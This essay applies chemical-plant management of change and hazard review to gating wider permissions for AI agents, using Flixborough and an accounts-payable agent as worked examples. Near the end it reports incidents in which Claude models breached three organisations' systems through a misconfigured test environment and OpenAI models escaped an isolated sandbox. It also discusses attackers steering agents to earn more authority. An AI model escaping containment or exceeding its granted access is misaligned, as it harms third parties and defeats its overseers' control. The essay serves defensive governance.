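# Management of change and hazard review as gates for widening AI agents' permissions

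## Change review in process plants and permissions in AI agents

Management of change (MOC) is the written procedure by which a plant reviews and authorises a modification before making it. Chemical plants rely on it because a small change, such as an extra valve or a different way of starting up, can undo protections built into the original design. It works alongside hazard review, in which a team, before a system is built or changed, searches methodically for ways it could cause harm. *Management of Change* (2017), which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre wrote for inspectors of hazardous sites, states that the procedure aims to ensure that a change introduces no unforeseen hazard and does not unknowingly increase the risk from an existing one. A plant may still accept more risk if someone has noticed it and agreed to it.

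People who run AI agents face a similar decision. An agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions through tools over several steps. Its owners may first give it read-only access to a few records and later let it send messages, change files or spend money. Whether the process industries' way of reviewing changes could govern those later permissions depends on what it involves, and one accident did much to shape it.

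### The temporary pipe at Flixborough

In 1974 the Nypro works at Flixborough, in North Lincolnshire, was the only plant in the United Kingdom making caprolactam, the raw material of nylon 6. One section passed cyclohexane, a liquid comparable with petrol, through a chain of six reactors at 155°C and a pressure of about 8.8 kg/cm². Each reactor stood 14 inches lower than the one before, so the liquid flowed down the chain by gravity. The Court of Inquiry, whose findings the Department of Employment published as *The Flixborough disaster* (1975), heard 173 witnesses and reconstructed how the plant was destroyed.

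On the evening of 27 March 1974, staff noticed cyclohexane leaking from Reactor 5. The next morning the plant manager found a crack about six feet long, and managers and engineers met and decided to remove the reactor, connect Reactor 4 to Reactor 6 with a bypass pipe, and restart. The section was running again by 4 am on 1 April.

The openings to be joined were 28 inches across, but the widest suitable pipe on site was 20. Because the two reactors stood at different heights, the pipe needed a dog-leg, and the fitters bolted it between two expansion bellows, flexible joints that take up movement as the metal heats. Somebody checked that the pipe could carry the flow and that a straight pipe of that width could hold the pressure, but nobody calculated how the pressure would affect a bent one. It pushed on the bellows with a force of about 38 tonnes, and because the two ends were out of line,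 the whole assembly tended to turn. The engineers did not consult the British Standard or the bellows manufacturer's guide, either of which would have warned them, and their only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. One engineer sketched a proper support for the pipe, but he did not insist on it and nobody fitted it.

Testing might still have caught the mistake. The staff pressurised the pipe to 9 kg/cm² to look for leaks, although the plant's safety valves opened only at 11. A strength test to the British Standard would have gone above 11, and in the court's judgment it would almost certainly have broken the assembly and so averted the disaster. (The UK regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, lists a complete absence of pressure testing among the failings in HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*. The court's account is the more exact: the staff did test the pipe,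 for the wrong property.)

The bypass held for two months. At about 4.53 pm on Saturday 1 June, during another start-up, it tore open, and the escaping cyclohexane formed a vapour cloud that exploded. The explosion killed 28 people on the site, 18 of them in the control room, and injured 36 more; the toll would have been much higher on a weekday. It also damaged 1,821 houses in the district.

Engineers have since argued about the trigger. Turney's *Flixborough 50 Years On* recounts that the chemist Ralph King suggested water had met the hot cyclohexane, flashed into steam and suddenly raised the pressure, and that later laboratory work for the regulator confirmed such a surge was possible. King thought a well-designed plant would probably have survived it. The modification was the weak point on either account.

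The court found no sign that Nypro put production before safety, and it cleared everyone of knowingly taking a dangerous course. It did conclude that they had overlooked the danger because they wanted to get the plant running again. The post of works engineer was vacant, nobody else on site had the mechanical training to spot the problem, and those at the meeting treated the bypass as a routine plumbing job. Trevor Kletz, then a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, said that the men who built the pipe "did not know what they did not know". Telling them to be careful would have achieved little, since they believed they already were, so they needed a rule that made them stop whether or not they saw a reason to.

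The court recommended that any modification should meet the same standards of design, construction, testing and maintenance as the original plant. It did not single out temporary modifications, but Kletz (1976), in *Must Plant Modifications Lead to Accidents?*, concluded that the recommendation covered them too, and advised his colleagues to avoid the word "temporary" altogether. His division of ICI had by then decided that a competent manager and a competent engineer must authorise every modification in writing, "however cheap, temporary or permanent". One cheap modification had killed two men. Somebody had blanked off a storage tank's six-inch vent, leaving only a three-inch branch as a vent. The branch choked, and compressed air at 75 psi burst the tank, which was built for 5 psi. The only paperwork required for that modification was a clearance certificate.

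Kletz also described a bypass that went well. In 1972, after a hole appeared in a large vessel at another plant, engineers replaced the vessel with a 36-inch pipe with two bends. They designed the pipe and its supports in the drawing office and inspected the connected equipment for the same damage. The work took nine days, several more than Nypro had spent, which suggests that a proper review at Flixborough would have meant a few more days of lost production.

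### What the US rule requires

American plants have had a legal duty of this kind since the 1990s. OSHA (1992), the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, issued its rule on process safety in February of that year, and the rule took effect on 26 May. It applies to processes that hold certain chemicals above threshold quantities, or 10,000 pounds or more of flammable gas or liquid, with some exceptions. The part on management of change is paragraph (l) of OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, which lawyers cite as 29 CFR 1910.119(l). Employers must have written procedures for managing changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and to facilities that affect a covered process. Those procedures must ensure that five matters receive attention before any change. The Nypro managers faced no such rule, but it is easy to see what each item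 would have asked of them:

- **The technical basis for the change.** Why should a bent pipe between two bellows hold at working pressure?
- **Its impact on safety and health.** What follows if it does not hold?
- **Modifications to operating procedures.** At least one technician let the pressure run slightly past its working level during start-up and then vented the excess. This was harmless on the original plant, where the safety valves would have opened before anything broke. With the bypass in place it no longer was.
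- **The necessary time period.** How long will the bypass stay in?
- **Authorisation requirements.** Who can approve a piece of mechanical design while the works engineer's post is empty?

Before start-up, the employer must also inform and train the operators, maintenance staff and contractors whose work the change affects. The employer must update any of the plant's safety information or operating procedures that the change makes out of date.

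A replacement in kind, which OSHA defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification, does not require management of change. A plant can replace a worn valve with another of the same specification under this exemption, but replacing a steel valve with a brass one is a change, an example OSHA gives in its guidance. The exemption keeps ordinary maintenance out of the procedure, but it works only if a specification exists and someone has read it.

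Paragraph (l) requires an employer to address five matters but does not specify what counts as a good answer. Much of the substance comes from the process hazard analysis, OSHA's name for the hazard review of a whole process. The employer first compiles written information on the chemicals, technology and equipment, including safe upper and lower limits for variables such as temperature and pressure, and the consequences of going outside them. A team then analyses the process using a recognised method. OSHA's list of methods includes HAZOP, the hazard and operability study, in which the team applies guide words such as "more" or "reverse" to each part of a design. At least one member must know the particular process, and one must know the method. The employer must resolve the team's recommendations, document how, and keep the analysis for the life of the process.

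A proposed change would depart from what that team examined, and the amount of new analysis it needs varies. OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)*, the advisory appendix to the rule, says that a checklist reviewed by an authorised person may be enough for a minor, well-understood change, while a complex one may need a hazard evaluation and approval from several departments. *Plant modification / Change procedures*, from the British regulator HSE, similarly says that no modification should be made without a traceable review, but that a competent person decides what level of HAZOP, if any, is needed. It adds that a change may affect distant parts of the plant, so the search for hazards has to extend beyond the altered component.

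Before an approved change goes into operation, a pre-startup safety review checks that what was built matches what was approved. OSHA requires this review for new facilities, and for modified ones when the modification is significant enough to alter the written safety information. Before any hazardous chemical enters the process, the reviewers confirm that construction and equipment follow the design specification, that adequate procedures are in place, that operators have been trained, and that a modified facility has been through management of change. The review is meant to find gaps like the one at Flixborough, where a support existed only as a sketch.

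At least every five years, a qualified team must update and revalidate the hazard analysis so that it matches the current process. Kletz had noticed that reviewing each change on its own is not enough. On one new plant, the start-up team had tried to think through the consequences of every modification as they made it. A year later, a second review of the pressure-relief system found twelve places where the original review's assumptions no longer held.

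Temporary changes go through the same procedure, but OSHA also advises employers to set a time limit and monitor it, because these changes otherwise tend to become permanent. The Joint Research Centre recommends a new approval for any extension and a formal check at the end that the plant has returned to its earlier state or moved to a new one that has passed review.

### Agents, tools and permissions

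Management of change already covers software. OSHA's guidance counts "computer program revisions" among equipment changes, and the Energy Institute's *Guidance on meeting expectations of EI process safety management framework element 12* lists software and control systems among the things whose changes need managing. However, these documents concern programs that help run a plant, and an agent's behavior is less fixed because it chooses its own next step.

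An agent affects the world only through its tools. A tool is a function the agent can call to read from or act on something outside itself, such as a database query or a payment. A permission is a rule that lets the agent use a tool, read a body of data, or act without a person's approval. Its authority is everything it may do at a given time, together with the limits and the approvals that apply. Authority can widen in three ways:

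- The owners add a tool, and an agent that could only read email can now send it.
- They open more data to it, for example every customer's file where it used to see one.
- They drop an approval, so that an action which used to wait for a person now goes straight through.

The third way is easy to miss, since the agent has the same tools and data as before. Plant practice already covers it. An approval step is part of a procedure, and OSHA's rule covers changes to procedures. The Joint Research Centre also counts a change in how work is approved and checked as an organisational change, like a cut in staff.

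In a process plant, an operator may adjust temperatures and flows freely within established limits and needs a change review only to go outside them. Similarly, an AI agent choosing among its permitted actions is working within its limits, and a gate might be needed only when those limits change.

### An accounts-payable agent

Suppose a company uses an agent in accounts payable, the office that pays suppliers' bills. The agent handles 2,000 invoices a month and has three tools, which let it read an invoice, read the vendor's record, and draft a payment. It cannot send money. A staff member reviews each draft and either releases the payment or sends the draft back.

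The owners now want the agent to release payments of up to €500 to vendors already on file without a person's approval. The request combines two of the three kinds of widening, because the agent gains the power to release payments and a person no longer checks these drafts. If every invoice fell under the ceiling and the agent paid each one once, up to €1 million a month could leave the company without a person's approval. The real figure would presumably be far lower, but it depends on the mix of invoices, which the request omits.

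It would be natural to grant this in an afternoon, because the amounts are small, the staff are busy, and an administrator can reverse the setting as quickly as she made it. Kletz's dangerous minor modifications looked much the same to the people making them. The changes were too cheap to need financial approval, and sensible people made them to help production. However, a wrong payment of €500 would not kill anyone, and OSHA limits its rule to processes that could cause a catastrophe. Mundy, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, an article in the same anniversary series as Turney's, also warns that an inefficient change procedure may delay safety improvements or tempt people to bypass it.

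This raises the narrow question of whether this particular request should have to pass a formal gate before anyone switches the permission on, and the wider question of whether such a gate could work for agents in general. A reactor stays the same unless somebody alters it, and its designers can write down what it is for. Agents may change too quickly for a review to keep up, and many have tasks so open-ended that a team could not list the ways they might go wrong. The accounts-payable agent is a favourable case on both counts, so if the method fails there, it is unlikely to succeed with more ambitious agents.

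## Which changes widen an agent's authority

Letting the accounts-payable agent release payments clearly widens its authority. It is harder to tell whether many other changes do, such as a new version of the underlying model, a supplier's rewrite of a tool, or a limit raised for a week to clear a backlog. The company needs a rule for deciding which changes to review. Industrial plants face the same problem whenever a pump wears out, and their rule starts by exempting some changes from review.

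### Replacement in kind needs a specification

Plants let replacements in kind go ahead without a review. SAFTENG's *Replacement in Kind… is it really?*, a safety consultant's blog post, notes that OSHA and the US Environmental Protection Agency define a replacement in kind but never define a change. In practice, then, a change is anything that doesn't satisfy the design specification. OSHA requires plants to keep design information, including materials of construction, piping and instrument diagrams, and the design basis of the pressure-relief system. An engineer can compare a new valve with those documents.

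AXA XL Risk Consulting's *Replacement in Kind* (2020), a guideline from an insurer's advisory arm, describes the exemption of like-for-like replacements from review as a paradox, because someone has to review the work to know that it qualifies. It recommends keeping a list of cases already reviewed, so that staff can compare new ones with them. It also warns that manufacturers often alter gasket materials or pressure ratings, so a part ordered as a straight replacement may differ from the old one. In one of its examples, a plant replaces a rising-stem valve with a valve of another type. If the operating procedure tells the operator to open the valve by a set number of turns, the replacement counts as a change, even if the new valve fits the pipe and holds the pressure.

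What specification does an agent have that a replacement could satisfy? Its tools can have one. The specification of a payment tool can state which inputs it accepts, which account it draws on and what limit it enforces. If the company moves that tool to a new server and it still meets the specification, this is a replacement in kind. (AXA XL's list has a plant equivalent, the same process control format running on different but equivalent hardware.)

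The model has nothing comparable. Its developer may publish a version number, test scores and a description of the inputs it accepts, but none of these shows how the model will handle an invoice with two different totals. A new model can accept the same inputs, call the same tools and still act differently. Suppose the old model left the amount blank whenever an invoice was unclear, and the clerk who checks the drafts learned to look for blanks. The new model fills in its best guess instead. This breaches no specification, but the clerk's check no longer works, much as counting turns would no longer work with the new valve.

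The owners could write a specification for this job, such as 300 past invoices with the correct outcome for each, and accept any model that passes. That would be worth doing, but a valve's pressure rating covers every pressure up to a stated value, while the test covers those 300 invoices and gives some confidence about similar ones. A new model can therefore pass the test without being a replacement in kind the way a valve is.

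It is also hard to define mechanically when an agent is still the same agent. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) considers a rule that cancels a permission whenever any byte of the agent's state changes. This rule catches every change, including many harmless ones. A rule that checks only the list of tools misses changes to the agent's instructions, its memory, its ability to delegate work and the controls around it. A company will do better to compare what the agent may do before and after the change.

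### Comparing two authorities

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, defines that comparison exactly. One authority contains another if it is at least as permissive in every dimension. The dimensions include the actions allowed, the resources the agent may touch, limits on value, the degree of autonomy, rights to delegate, required human approvals, and how long the authority lasts. If authority B contains authority A, then B allows every request that A allows.

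Suppose the accounts-payable agent may already release payments of up to €500 to any vendor on file. A proposed change can then go one of three ways:

- **Expansion.** The limit rises to €800 and everything else stays the same. The new authority contains the old one.
- **Contraction.** The limit falls to €300, and the old authority contains the new one.
- **Lateral move.** The limit rises to €800, but only for 20 named vendors. A payment of €700 to one of the 20 now goes through, while a payment of €200 to anybody else needs a person again. Neither authority contains the other.

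A lateral move counts as a widening for the gate, because it lets the agent do something it could not do before. Such moves deserve some suspicion, since the proposer can honestly present one as a tightening, as in "We have cut the list from all our vendors to 20." Zhang and Zhang's model likewise lets an agent's authority shrink at any time but requires evidence for an expansion or a lateral move.

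A change widens an agent's authority if it allows at least one request that the old rules would have refused or held for a person to review.

Whether a change widens an agent's authority depends on which requests the system will allow, so reviewing one setting at a time can mislead. Suppose an agent's payments are limited to €500 each and €500 a day in total. Raising the single-payment limit to €1,000 has no effect, because the daily limit still blocks anything above €500. If somebody later raises the daily limit to €1,000, expecting to allow two €500 payments, the agent can also make a single payment of €1,000. A reviewer who saw only the second request would miss this.

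Shajari uses "expansion" only for moves below a ceiling that the agent's owner has declared, and treats raising the ceiling as a separate decision. The distinction is useful for a gate because it shows which widenings need a new review. For example, the owners might approve a ceiling of €500, start the agent at €100, and write down what evidence will justify each step up. The steps to €500 are still widenings, but the owners have already reviewed them, so only the evidence needs checking. A step to €600 would raise the ceiling, so it needs a new review.

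Zhang and Zhang also use a fixed ceiling, which only a new grant from the user can raise. They accept task results and error rates as evidence for how much authority to switch on below the ceiling, but not for raising it. This evidence often comes from the same session that would benefit from more authority, so an attacker steering the agent could otherwise have it behave well until the ceiling rose as high as the attacker wanted.

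They also prove that the ceiling holds under certain assumptions. The proof starts by assuming that an action's real effects fall within the effects requested. A monitor outside the agent admits the request only if it falls within the authority active at that moment, and active authority never exceeds the ceiling, so every effect stays below the ceiling. The first step looks the weakest in practice, since it fails whenever a tool does more than its call suggests. The result also requires every protected effect to pass through the monitor. Zhang and Zhang have not measured how often either condition holds in deployed systems.

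### Changes that move no permission

Replacing an agent's model without changing its permissions does not widen its authority under the test above, because the rules allow the same requests as before. The change still seems to need review.

Shajari calls a change "authorization-relevant" if it could affect the grounds on which the agent holds its authority, or the approval of a particular action. The change is "authority-material" only if a fresh assessment of those grounds changes the agent's authority.

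Shajari's main example is a trading agent whose permission to trade live rests partly on an evaluation of its model. If the owners swap in a model that nobody has assessed, the evaluation is still genuine and in date, but it may no longer apply because it describes the old model. Whether the agent keeps its permission then depends on the remaining evidence and the owners' policy. An evaluation can also stop applying when the agent has not changed, for example if the market becomes more volatile than it was in the tests. Other events can stop an order without changing the agent's general permission. If a compliance officer withdraws clearance for one $8,000 order, that order stops, but the agent's general limit stays at $10,000. A fall in the account balance may make an order impossible without affecting whether the agent was allowed to place it.

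This sorting only works if somebody has recorded which evidence supports each permission. Shajari tested the idea with a prototype in one field, using a simulated broker, and leaves detecting unknown changes as an open research problem. The easier part, writing down the reasons for an approval at the time, needs no special software.

Zhang and Zhang reach a similar result by giving each permission a "transition envelope", a list of the kinds of change that leave it in force. Any other change suspends the permission, however small the agent's next action would be. In one of their examples, a user authorises a coding agent to diagnose a failing test. While working, the agent saves untrusted output from a tool as a rule for later use, or replaces a local test with one that runs over a network. Without the suspension, the altered agent would inherit a permission based on the user's assessment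 of the earlier one.

Both papers distinguish what an agent is able to do from what it may do. Suppose the accounts-payable agent may also write to vendors about disputed invoices, and a new model lets it negotiate where the old one could only fill in a template. Its permission is the same, but it can do far more with it. The change needs a review because bad negotiating would hurt the company whether or not the permission had changed. It is still useful to keep the word "widening" for permissions, because the owners can find a widening by comparing two sets of rules, whereas they have to test for a new ability. If every gain in ability also counted, almost every new model would be a widening, and the term would no longer help anyone sort changes.

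A review is therefore due in either of two situations:

1. The change widens the agent's authority.
2. The change undermines a reason for which the owners approved a permission the agent already has.

The second condition also covers lost protections. Switching off the payment log doesn't let the agent make any new requests, but the owners may have agreed to the €500 limit because they could check the log each evening. Plants treat lost protections the same way. OSHA's *Examples of Changes that Should Be Considered for Inclusion*, a list for people designing a change procedure, includes interlocks and safety systems alongside the process equipment.

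### Hard cases

The table applies the two conditions to eight changes. Several come from the classes of change listed by Zhang and Zhang, who let the terms of each permission determine the response. Some of the verdicts here are stricter. A sub-agent is a second agent that the first can give part of its work to.

| Change | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model upgrade | No widening, but review | The rules allow the same requests. The tests behind the existing permissions describe the old model. |
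| A new read-only tool | Widening | The agent can see data it could not see before, and what it reads may influence what it does with its other tools. |
| A tool whose supplier alters it silently | Widening if the tool can now do more; otherwise review | The name on the permission is the same, but the effects behind it may differ. Until somebody has checked, the owners should assume that they do. |
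| A spending limit raised from €500 to €800 | Widening | Payments between the two figures used to wait for a person. |
| Approval removed for one class of action | Widening | Tools and data stay the same, but the action now happens without anyone looking at it. |
| A permission for one week | Widening | The agent may do something new during that week. The end date limits how long the company is exposed, but not what can happen in the meantime. |
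| Two harmless tools that together can leak data | Widening when the second arrives | The second tool adds an action. The review has to consider it together with the first. |
| A new sub-agent | Widening if it may do anything the first agent could not, or if delegation itself is new; otherwise review | Even with a narrower authority, the sub-agent is something the owners have not assessed. |

A permission should describe effects as well as tool names, because a tool can change without its owners knowing. After an update, a tool that reads vendor records might also send each query to an outside service for analysis, while the company's list of permissions would stay the same. How the owners could notice such an update is a separate problem, related to whether formal review can keep pace.

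Plants put temporary changes through the full procedure, and their experience supports doing the same with the one-week permission. Clarke, a risk engineer who has inspected plants for insurers for nearly 25 years, often found "temporary" hoses that had been in place for months. Clarke (2019), in *Common Failures in Management of Change*, gives 30 days as the typical time limit for temporary changes. Someone has to disconnect a hose, but software can end an agent's permission automatically on a set date. The owners would then need to check only that the permission had expired and that nobody had come to depend on it.

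The hardest case is two tools that are harmless separately but not together. Suppose the agent can already read vendors' bank details, and the owners propose to let it send email outside the company. Reading the details discloses nothing to outsiders, and sending email is fairly safe for an agent with no access to secrets. The ordering classifies the email tool as a widening, so the change still goes through the gate. However, the comparison lists only one new action, "send email", and omits the more important consequence, that bank details can now leave the company. Zhang and Zhang exclude information flows between separately permitted effects from their proof. Shajari leaves to future work a version of the problem in which authorised actions by several agents combine into something unsafe.

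Plants have the same difficulty with safety systems. Clarke warns that staff may authorise bypasses one at a time, each with its own risk assessment, until several related layers of protection are out of action together. One company he visited had done what he calls a mammoth piece of work, mapping all its safety-critical systems so that staff who isolated one could see which others they must not isolate. An agent with a dozen tools has only 66 possible pairs, so a first list of pairs that it should not have together looks feasible. Finding dangerous combinations of three or more tools, or of a tool and a careless supervisor, requires a method such as STPA.

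### The European test for a substantial modification

The EU's AI Act has a comparable trigger. It imposes its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, meaning those whose intended purpose bears on safety or on people's rights. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) explains that the provider must assess the system again after a "substantial modification," meaning a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

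These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review (July 2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reported that an amending law had moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety rules. Paying suppliers is not on the list, so the duties would probably not apply to the accounts-payable agent at all.

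Even so, the European test is useful because it covers purpose and compliance, whereas the ordering covers authority. The two often give the same result. Human oversight is required for high-risk systems, so removing an approval could well affect compliance. But raising a limit from €500 to €600 widens the agent's authority and might affect neither compliance nor purpose. The European test is broader in another respect. If the company started using the agent's summaries of vendor records to decide which suppliers to drop, the agent would have a new purpose but need no new permission. Neither of the two conditions for review clearly covers that change unless the owners wrote down the agent's purpose when they approved its permissions, which seems a good reason to do so.

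The exemption for changes foreseen in the original assessment is the part most worth borrowing. The US Food and Drug Administration has a similar arrangement for medical software. As Ferrario and Hatherley describe it, the developer specifies in advance which changes to expect and how to make them safely, then monitors how the software performs in use. The owners of the accounts-payable agent could do the same when they approve the €500 limit, by stating what evidence would justify €800 and who would check it. The forecast has to be specific, because a clause such as "we may update the model from time to time" would exempt every future model without anyone having examined it.

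Ferrario and Hatherley point to another gap. Retraining and similar updates can stay within what the law permits and still change how people ought to rely on a system's outputs. Users learn over time when to trust the system, and an update can make that knowledge wrong without their realizing it. Telling users about every update would overload them, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose notifying them only when a change passes a set threshold. The clerk who looks for blank amounts would need that notice before the new model processed its first invoice.

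## Running a change review for one new permission

The owners have asked to let the accounts-payable agent release payments of up to €500 to vendors already on file. This would widen the agent's permissions, so the request has to pass the gate. *When MOC Meets LOPA* (Hoff, 2012) divides a plant's management-of-change procedure into eight stages: initiation, scoping, design of the change, impact analysis, approval, implementation, pre-startup safety review and close-out. Hoff likens each stage to an independent layer of protection, a safeguard that can still catch a problem the earlier ones missed.

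Management approval adds little protection if it isn't independent of the hazard review. Suppose the hazard review misses one problem in ten, and so does the manager who approves the change. If their misses are unrelated, one problem in a hundred gets past both. If the manager reads only the review team's summary, she will miss nearly everything the team missed, and the figure stays close to one in ten. It therefore helps if a different person handles each stage and looks at something other than the form.

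A completed request might look like this, with invented figures for the company's invoices:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | The agent releases payments of up to €500 to vendors on file. At present a clerk releases each one. |
| Reason | Clerks spend about 45 hours a month on these drafts. |
| Technical basis | Last month 900 of the 2,000 invoices would have qualified, worth €160,000 in all. The payment tool enforces the limits. |
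| Alternative | A clerk scans a daily list and releases the whole batch. |
| Screening | Full review |
| Hazard review | Findings attached, each with an owner and a response |
| Conditions | At most €10,000 a day. No payment to a vendor whose bank details changed in the past 30 days. A clerk reads the payment log every evening. |
| Expiry | The permission ends after 90 days unless the authoriser renews it. |
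| Authoriser | The head of finance |
| Pre-start check | An engineer who did not set up the change tries to break each limit. |
| Limited start | €100 per payment and €1,500 a day, for 20 working days |
| Documents | List of permissions, clerks' instructions, plan for recovering a wrong payment |
| Close-out | The head of finance signs once every action is complete. |

Much of what we know about how these stages go wrong comes from auditors. *Practical experience with Management of Change* (Laughland, 2018) summarises audits by Laughland's firm, ABB Consulting, at five sites, including a gas terminal, a refinery and a power station. Clarke drew on his visits for insurers. Their findings are better evidence of which failures recur than of how common they are, because neither counted how often each failure occurs, and a site that calls in a consultant may not be typical.

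### The request and its technical basis

Laughland's list of recurring problems begins with sites that had no clear definition of a change. The refinery's auditors asked for one, and the power station had never settled which edits to an operating procedure could skip the review. Without a definition, people can't tell when a review is required. The accounts-payable office can use the two conditions already described and review a change if it widens the agent's authority or undermines a reason for an earlier approval.

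The Joint Research Centre recommends that any staff member be able to start a review. That would suit the accounts office, where a clerk may notice before the agent's owners do that it has started handling something new.

The technical basis gives the company's reasons for expecting the change to work. For a pipe, it would include a stress calculation. For this request, it has to cover how many payments are involved, how well the agent has drafted such payments so far, and what stops a payment that breaks the rules. The €500 limit holds whatever the agent tries if the payment tool refuses anything larger, but the agent may fail to follow a limit that exists only as an instruction. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls for reliability impact assessments, and one would belong here because the clerks need to know whether the agent will be as dependable without them.

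The Joint Research Centre also wants the same information for each alternative under consideration. For example, a clerk could scan a list of 40 drafts each day and release them together, which might save the company most of the 45 hours and still keep a person looking at the payments. The clerk might soon stop reading the list, but the owners should still have to explain why they prefer to remove her.

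### A short review or a full one

Some changes need only a brief review. Clarke has seen companies require a HAZOP for every change, which created massive backlogs and led to small changes going through without any review. Some companies had hundreds or thousands of open requests, many of which nobody planned to carry out. Laughland found that most firms use one form for everything and that staff resent collecting signatures from several departments. He suspects that some companies added signatures because experienced people had left and nobody quite trusted their replacements. He suggests using a short form and a long one.

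*Why Sometimes May be Neglected Management of Change?* (Gambetti, Casalli and Chisari, 2013) reports that 1,000 work orders contain about 50 to 100 changes that need the procedure, of which 5 to 10 are potentially high-risk. The paper attributes these figures to "another study" without naming it, so they deserve little weight, but one full review for every nine short ones would at least be manageable.

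Who decides which form to use? Clarke found that a points system, based on the hazards involved, tends to work better than a fixed rule for each type of change. An agent's owners could give one point for each "yes" to these questions:

- Does the change let money or data leave the company?
- Does it remove a person's check?
- Would a mistake be hard to reverse?
- Does it create a combination of tools that nobody has reviewed?

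A request that scores two points or more gets a full review. The payment request scores three, because a bank transfer to the wrong account can be hard to get back. If the owners foresaw an increase from €100 to €200 in an earlier approval, that increase needs only a check of the evidence they asked for.

A scoring system will still miss some dangerous changes. Clarke describes a fire at an experimental plant for turning brown coal into oil. Somebody had insulated a pipe carrying hydrogen at about 840°C. The designers had meant the pipe's outer skin to run at about 135°C, which kept the steel cool enough to stay strong. With the insulation on, the skin reached an estimated 300°C, and the steel weakened over a series of start-ups and shutdowns until it broke. The plant carried out HAZOPs on its key process changes, but insulating a pipe hardly looks like one. Clarke doubts that many companies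 would have studied it, or that a team without a materials specialist would have found the problem. The people who ordered the insulation needed to know that the pipe had to lose heat to stay strong, and they could not have learned that from a points system.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends similar sorting for AI agents in *Augment change management to accommodate technical improvements and business requirements*. It classifies each change by technical scope (a change to the prompt, a tool, the model or the architecture) and by business impact, which runs from none to "compliance-affecting". Together, these determine who must approve the change, how much documentation it needs and how thoroughly to test it. A rewording of the prompt with no business impact goes through quickly, while a new tool with compliance implications gets the full review. AWS wants business staff involved as well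 as engineers, because a technical review can miss effects on customers or company policy. Like Clarke, AWS warns that teams in a hurry will bypass the process if it is too burdensome.

This advice is sensible, though AWS reports no trial of it and sells services to companies that build agents. It also has a gap, because removing the clerk's approval may only change a value in a settings file, with no new prompt, tool, model or architecture. The change would look technically trivial, so the company would depend on somebody rating its business impact correctly. Adding a category for changes in authority would fix this.

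### Hazard review, conditions and approval

The hazard review could use HAZOP, STPA or, for a short review, a checklist. Laughland found that sites often had no guidance on when to use HAZOP and when another method would be enough, and the power station needed to train the people making that choice. The team matters as much as the method, and for the payment request it should include a clerk who handles invoices, an engineer who knows the payment tool, someone who has dealt with supplier fraud, and a leader trained in the method.

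Teams also find problems that nobody fixes. When OSHA inspected American refineries between 2007 and 2011, it issued 52 citations for hazard-review findings that employers had not addressed, the third most common item in the breakdown that Laughland reproduces. The form therefore requires an owner and a response for each finding. The response may be a new condition, a test, or a decision to accept the risk.

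The conditions in the table greatly reduce how much money can leave without a person's approval. The original sentence allowed up to €1 million a month, but a cap of €10,000 a day limits the agent to €220,000 in a month of 22 working days. These invoices average about €7,300 a day, so on most days the cap would have no effect. On days when the invoices exceed the cap, the remaining drafts would go to a clerk as before.

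The design may change after the team has finished its review. *An Analysis of Common Causes of Major Losses* (Jarvis and Goddard, 2017) reports some large losses in which builders had switched to a different construction material after the HAZOP. The equivalent here would be an engineer who discovers that the payment tool cannot check when a vendor's bank details changed, and drops that condition to finish on time. The request should then go back to the team.

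An expiry date on a permanent permission goes further than plant practice. Removing a valve every 90 days to check whether it was still needed would be impractical, but a permission is easy to end. The date makes somebody review the invoices, the vendors and the agent again. The authoriser may start renewing the permission out of habit, so they should have to see the past 90 days' errors before signing.

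The authoriser must be a named person who understands the change. At the gas terminal, auditors asked for a way to ensure that only trained people could approve changes, and several other sites had never defined what competence the job required. At the chemical plant they audited after a serious incident, they wanted proper handovers for critical safety roles, including any unfinished actions. People who authorise agents' permissions will also change jobs. If the head of finance leaves on day 60, her successor needs to know that a permission expires on day 90 and why its conditions were set.

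Clarke thinks the refinery manager need not sign everything, and neither does a finance director. The head of finance is a reasonable person to approve this request because she answers for wrong payments. The manager whose staff would save 45 hours a month is a less suitable approver because the saving is a reason to say yes.

### The pre-start check

The Joint Research Centre recommends giving final authorisation only after the pre-start check. The head of finance would therefore first approve the change so that the engineers can set it up, then let the agent use the new permission only after somebody has confirmed that the live system matches what she approved.

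The check for the payment request could take an hour. An engineer uses a test account to try to release €101, pay a vendor who is not on file, pay a vendor whose bank details changed last week, and exceed the day's total. The tool should refuse every attempt. A successful payment of €90 would not show that the limit works, just as the leak test at Flixborough could not show that the pipe was strong enough. The engineer also confirms that the log records each attempt, that the expiry date is in the system, and that a clerk can switch the permission off.

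A case from July 2026 shows what happens when a boundary is written down but not enforced. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. eWeek's *Claude AI Models Compromised Real Systems After Test Environment Was Misconfigured* (2026) reports that the models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice target and find something hidden there. Nobody had meant the models to reach anything else.

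Anthropic said a configuration error had left internet access available, according to Valverde's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* (2026). The company attributed this to a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner, not to any deliberate attempt by the models to escape. It suspended its cyber evaluations, notified the organisations and strengthened its controls. Anthropic had found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 evaluation runs, according to PBS News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026).

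No one had decided to give the models access to the internet, so there was no request for a reviewer to turn down. A check of the environment before the first run would have had a good chance of catching the error. In such a check, someone tries to reach an outside address from inside the environment, and the run doesn't start if they get a response. The testing partner's role resembles that of an outside contractor at a plant. Laughland notes that companies often hire contractors to design large projects, and that these contractors know nothing about the plant's own change procedure. When two organisations share a job, each can easily assume that the other has taken a safety step, such as closing a valve.

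This kind of check shows only that the barrier exists. Anthropic had started its review after OpenAI disclosed that several OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. That environment might well have passed the same check.

### Starting small and being able to stop

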